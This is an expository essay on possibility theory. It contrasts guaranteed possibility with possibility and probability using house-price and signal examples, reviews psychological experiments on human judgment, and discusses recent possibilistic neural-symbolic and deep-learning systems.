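A probability interval from 0 to 1 is hard to narrow. Suppose a telescope picks up a signal that is ten times as likely if there is life near Sirius as if there is none. A person who starts with probability p for life ends with 10p/(1 + 9p). As p runs from 0 to 1, so does the result, so the interval stays as wide as before, no matter how many such signals arrive.

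Numerical possibility theory can avoid this problem by multiplying each hypothesis's degree of possibility by the likelihood it gives to the data, then rescaling so that the highest degree is 1. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train neural networks. In the Sirius example, both hypotheses start with degree 1, which represents total ignorance. After one signal, "life" still has degree 1 and "no life" has 0.1, so N(life) = 0.9. The table compares four ways of handling repeated, independent signals.

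| Signals | Probability of life, starting at 1/2 | Interval, starting from 0 to 1 | N(life), product | N(life), minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

Under the minimum, only the first signal has an effect, so confirmation cannot build up gradually. This is a serious drawback in science but a minor one for an agent who cannot tell whether the signals are independent.

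The product moves away from ignorance quickly because it ignores how common life is. Someone who knows that one star in a hundred has life near it would, after one signal, still give "no life" a probability of 0.91, above the limit of 0.1. The degrees are therefore not reliable upper limits on everyone's probability. They are still calibrated in the sense statisticians call validity, meaning that if there is no life, a signal that favours life by ten to one or more can occur at most one time in ten.

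Ordinary cases change π even less. Suppose an agent with no rules about a district hears of a thousand sales there, all in band 3. Then δ(3) = 1, but π is still 1 in every band, because a sale at one price doesn't rule out others. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the six bands' shares would now put the probability that the next sale falls in band 3 at 1,001/1,006, or 99.5 per cent. A buyer would be right to want that figure, and the agent can get something like it from π only by turning the frequencies into a rule.

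In exchange, a possibilistic base can be visibly incomplete or contradictory. Dubois and Prade note in the 1994 article that the builder of a Bayesian network asks the expert for exactly the numbers needed to determine one distribution. Such a network is never inconsistent, but its distribution depends on which questions the builder asked. An expert who has no idea about one of the numbers must still supply it, and users cannot see which numbers were guesses.

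### What support adds to lower and upper degrees

Possibility theory, Shafer's evidence theory and Walley's imprecise probabilities all separate disbelief from lack of belief. Dubois and Prade group the three in their crash course because each gives a proposition both a degree of support and a degree that reflects the lack of support for its negation. They also describe numerical possibility theory as the simplest non-trivial system of imprecise probabilities. The need to represent ignorance therefore does not favour possibility theory over the other two, and it gives no reason to adopt δ.

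Band 4 is the test for δ. For the price of one house, the frameworks give these values:

| | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting rate | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Lower and upper probability, belief and plausibility, or N and Π | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| δ and π | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Only the bottom row, δ, distinguishes band 3, which has a documented sale, from band 4. However, δ concerns the prices at which houses in the district can sell, while the other rows concern the price of one house. Imprecise probabilities can also describe what houses in the district can sell for. "Houses can sell in band 3" then has a lower and an upper probability of 1, while "houses can sell in band 4" has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. The lower probabilities equal the values of δ, and the upper probabilities equal those of π.

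The agreement is general. According to *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks*, pairs that satisfy δ ≤ π follow the same calculus as probability intervals. Each pair becomes the interval from δ to π, and merging pairs by taking the larger δ and the smaller π corresponds to intersecting the intervals. For example, if one source gives a band the pair (0, 0.3) and another gives it (0.2, 1), both methods yield 0.2 and 0.3. Neither method handles the clash in band 5, where the report gives the interval from 0.6 to 1 and the rules give 0 to 0.3, so the intersection is empty.

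The same paper illustrates how little the formulas settle what the numbers mean. It takes the lower number to be a degree of rejection, whereas Dubois and Prade take it to be a degree of support. Under the paper's interpretation, the pair (1, 1) means fully possible and fully rejected, which the paper calls inconsistent. Band 3, the best-documented band in the district, has this pair, so a programmer who took the formulas from one source and the interpretation from the other would flag it as a contradiction.

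Suppose a user asks a knowledge base whether houses in the district can sell for 350,000 euros. The system should be able to answer "yes, one has", "nothing excludes it, but there is no record", or "no, a rule excludes it". It cannot tell the first two answers apart with π alone, or the last two with δ alone. It needs two pieces of information for each price band, but they need not be π and δ.

Generalised possibilistic logic can distinguish certainty of p, certainty of "not p" and ignorance with necessity alone, because it can deny certainty of p without asserting certainty of "not p". For example, the system is certain that houses can sell in band 3, certain that they cannot sell in band 6, and not certain either way about band 4.

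Dubois and Prade's 2025 survey uses the same logic to explain the word "not" in answer-set programs, a type of logic program in which "not c" means that the program cannot derive c. Suppose a lender offers its standard rate if a house has insurance and "not flooded". In the logic, the lender offers the standard rate if it is certain that the house has insurance and fully possible that it has never flooded, so a missing flood record is enough to meet the second condition. A stricter lender would require certainty that the house has never flooded, which the same logic expresses with a different formula. Both policies depend on the difference between having no record of a flood and ruling one out, and neither uses δ.

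So a logic of certainty about feasible prices can express everything that δ can, but using δ and π together is simpler. With the logic, an agent has to reason about which of the 64 possible ranges is the real one, while the pair needs only twelve numbers and a check that δ does not exceed π. The pair also keeps information from reports separate from information from rules, which matters when an agent has to decide whether to give up a report or a rule.

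### A list of cases beside an ordinary model

An engineer might do this just as simply with ordinary tools, by keeping a table of past sales beside a probability model used for prediction. The program could then distinguish band 3 from band 4 by looking in the table to see whether each is possible for sure. The table would also keep the dates, the witnesses and the number of sales, which δ discards. A program that has to handle retractions needs the table anyway.

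The probability model is also useful for bands with no sales, because the probability it gives them depends on how many sales have been observed. With a uniform prior over the shares of the six bands, and two sales, one in band 3 and one in band 5, the next sale has a probability of 1/8 of falling in band 4. After two thousand sales with none in band 4, that probability is 1/2,006, while δ(4) is 0 in both cases.

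This objection is largely right for house sales. The table isn't connected to the rules, so somebody has to write a step that compares the sale in band 5 with the rule against it, decides which to keep, and adjusts the other. The coherence condition and the revision formulas supply that step, but a programmer could write it for the table in a few lines.

The objection is weaker where positive information does not consist of cases. A sign that permits parking on Saturday or Sunday applies to every car on every weekend, and no record of parked cars would contain the same information. Doctors who state that flu can certainly cause any fever from 38.5 to 39.5 degrees may be summarising thousands of patients whose records they no longer have. To store such statements, the engineer has to let an entry cover a set of states and carry a degree of reliability, and give each state the highest degree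 of any entry that covers it. The table is then a base of guaranteed possibility statements that determines δ.

### Whether people judge in this way

Psychologists have asked whether possibility theory describes human judgment, which is a separate question from whether a machine should use it. Eric Raufaste, Rui Da Silva Neves and Claudette Mariné published experiments on this in 2003. Da Silva Neves and Raufaste describe the method in *A psychological study of bipolarity in the possibilistic framework* (2005). Researchers derive the expected answers from the theory, give participants a task that calls for such judgments, and compare their ratings, choices or response times with those answers. In their view, earlier studies confirmed that possibility theory and possibilistic logic describe human judgment and reasoning well, and researchers should do the same with tasks that involve both positive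 and negative information. The earlier support therefore covers possibility and necessity but not δ.

In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste tested how people reason with default rules, which allow exceptions. They argue that classical logic and probability, the usual standards in such research, fit only a special case of human inference.

Da Silva Neves and Raufaste studied positive and negative information by reanalysing a famous experiment, Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, rather than running a new one. In the task, the experimenter has in mind a rule for triples of numbers and tells participants that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants propose other triples, hear "yes" or "no" each time, and announce the rule when they think they have found it. The rule is "three increasing numbers". Most participants first guess "three increasing even numbers" and then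 try triples that fit this guess, such as 8-10-12. They always hear "yes", so they never discover that the guess is too narrow. Wason regarded this habit as irrational and thought people should try triples that their guess excludes, such as 3-5-7.

In the reanalysis, a test can leave hypotheses impossible, guaranteed possible or merely not impossible, in decreasing order of certainty. Da Silva Neves and Raufaste go through the ways in which a guess and the real rule can overlap and count the outcomes:

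| Proposed triple | Impossible | Guaranteed possible | Merely not impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| fits the guess | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| does not fit the guess | 4 | 0 | 3 |

They conclude that triples that fit the guess leave less uncertainty overall, so that the participants' habit makes sense.

The count depends on calling a rule guaranteed possible as soon as one observed triple fits it. But only one rule is correct, and a triple that fits the other rules merely fails to exclude them. A "yes" shows that the triple, not the rule, is possible for sure. If the states are triples, the hidden rule is an unknown set of them, like the range of feasible prices. A "yes" then gives a triple δ = 1 and a "no" gives it π = 0, whether or not the participant's guess covers it, so the two notions of possibility give no reason to prefer either kind of test. The count also includes the case in which no triple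 fits both the guess and the rule, which cannot arise because 2-4-6 fits both. Da Silva Neves and Raufaste assume that all outcomes are equally likely, and they call for experiments on whether people rank the three kinds of result as the analysis does.

More recent experiments concern Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, which grades disbelief with whole numbers. Dubois and Prade's survey describes it as similar to possibility theory but with a different rule for conditioning. In the first three experiments of *Behavioural and theoretical support for ranking theory as an alternative model*, with 168, 63 and 200 participants, people consistently used such ranks to express disbelief. The ranks were logarithmically related to the same people's subjective probabilities, so each further step of disbelief meant dividing the probability by about the same factor. This is good evidence that people can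 grade disbelief, as Shackle supposed. But if one scale can be computed from the other, the ranks may be probabilities in another notation, and the experiments give no information about δ.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Dubois and Prade's survey of possibilistic logic (published at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025) covers applications from databases and access control to argumentation and information merging. Most of them rely on formulas (p, α), which express certainty and determine π. Guaranteed possibility appears in a few places, mainly in representing preferences and desires, merging logical bases, and version-space learning. Dubois and Prade call for a separate δ only where positive and negative information differ.

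The survey reports that many machine-learning results about which classical theories a program can learn in polynomial time extend to possibilistic logic. It also describes programs that learn layered rules, with one layer for normal cases and another for exceptions. Only one of the learning methods it lists, the bipolar version of version-space learning, keeps δ separate from π.

**Reading digits and applying rules.** Baaj and Marquis (2025), in *Π-NeSy*, combine a neural network with possibilistic rules. The network recognises simple things in an image and the rules draw conclusions from them. Their running example asks whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, are the same. For one image the network gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and 1 a probability of 0.1, which the system converts into possibilities of 1 and 0.1. Suppose that for the other image the converted degrees are 0.3 for 0 and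 1 for 1. With rules that are fully certain, each pair of digits gets the lower of its two degrees:

| Pair of digits | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The most possible pair is 0 and 1, so the system concludes that the digits differ. The two pairs with equal digits have a possibility of at most 0.3, so the conclusion is certain to degree 0.7.

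Each rule has two parameters, one for the certainty of "if p then q" and one for the certainty of its converse. The system learns them from examples by solving equations built from minimums and maximums. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, does not apply directly because these two functions are not differentiable everywhere. Baaj and Marquis tested the system on adding handwritten digits and on Sudoku puzzles made of digit images, and report that it performs well against other systems of its type. In principle, it also needs less computation to run than the probabilistic system DeepProbLog. Its inference is one matrix product in which minimum and maximum replace multiplication and addition, whereas DeepProbLog has to solve a counting problem for which no fast exact method is known.

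Π-NeSy reasons with possibility and necessity, without a separate support distribution. It starts from a single probability distribution, which brings back the problem that possibility theory was meant to solve. If its neural network gives the digits 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, both get possibility 1. The network may give these probabilities because the handwriting is halfway between the two digits, or because the image shows a letter and resembles nothing in its training data. Both cases then look like total ignorance, and no conversion can tell them apart because the probabilities are the same.

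**Recognising unfamiliar pictures.** Ni and colleagues try to represent the network's ignorance directly. They observe that possibility theory remains largely unexplored in deep learning. An ordinary image classifier gives each class a probability, and which probabilities it gives depends on its millions of adjustable weights. Ni and colleagues ask which probabilities remain possible after training:

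1. Every setting of the weights gets a degree of possibility according to how well it fits the training data, and the best-fitting setting gets 1.
2. For a given picture, a list of class probabilities gets the degree of the best-fitting weights that would produce it.
3. Since the second step is too expensive to compute, a network learns an approximation. It outputs one positive number for each class, and a smaller total means that more lists remain possible.

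They tested whether the method could tell the kind of pictures it was trained on from unfamiliar ones. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar pictures were photographs of house numbers, it scored 91.7 out of 100. The best rival that also used a single network scored 91.2, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. With training on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and the same house numbers, the method scored 73.3 and the rival 75.4. The method's clearest advantage was in classifying pictures when some classes had far fewer training examples than others. It was right 68.8 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent.

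The approximation is less cautious than the theory behind it. The training term that compares the approximation with the degrees from the second step penalises the network for leaving too much possible but never for excluding too much. Ni and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They penalise large output numbers for the wrong classes, and they argue that a function that begins at total ignorance falls only where the data force it to. But their formula requires every output number to exceed 1, so the network cannot represent total ignorance, even at the start. With two classes and both numbers at their lower limit of 1, the list (p, 1 − p) has possibility 4p(1 − p), so even odds get degree 1 and a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.36. The least informed state the network can reach therefore resembles a belief that the classes are equally likely. The tests do not detect this, because they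 require only that unfamiliar pictures get lower totals than familiar ones.

Other work in the area also relies on a single kind of degree. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) presents possibilistic modelling as a form of imprecise probability and develops a possibilistic version of variational inference, a standard way to approximate what a network has learned about its weights. The 2026 method that trains a classifier on annotators' possibility distributions works with π as well.

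δ could be useful for handling unfamiliar pictures. A photograph of a house number belongs to none of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, yet normalisation requires a possibility distribution over those classes to make at least one of them fully possible. The modeller can add an eleventh class for everything else, as Shackle added a residual hypothesis, but must then decide how possible it is. Support, measured by δ, has no such requirement and can be 0 for every class when no training picture resembles the new one. Hüllermeier's method of predicting from similar cases already works this way, but it needs a measure of similarity between pictures, and one learned by a network can be as unreliable on unfamiliar pictures as the network's probabilities.
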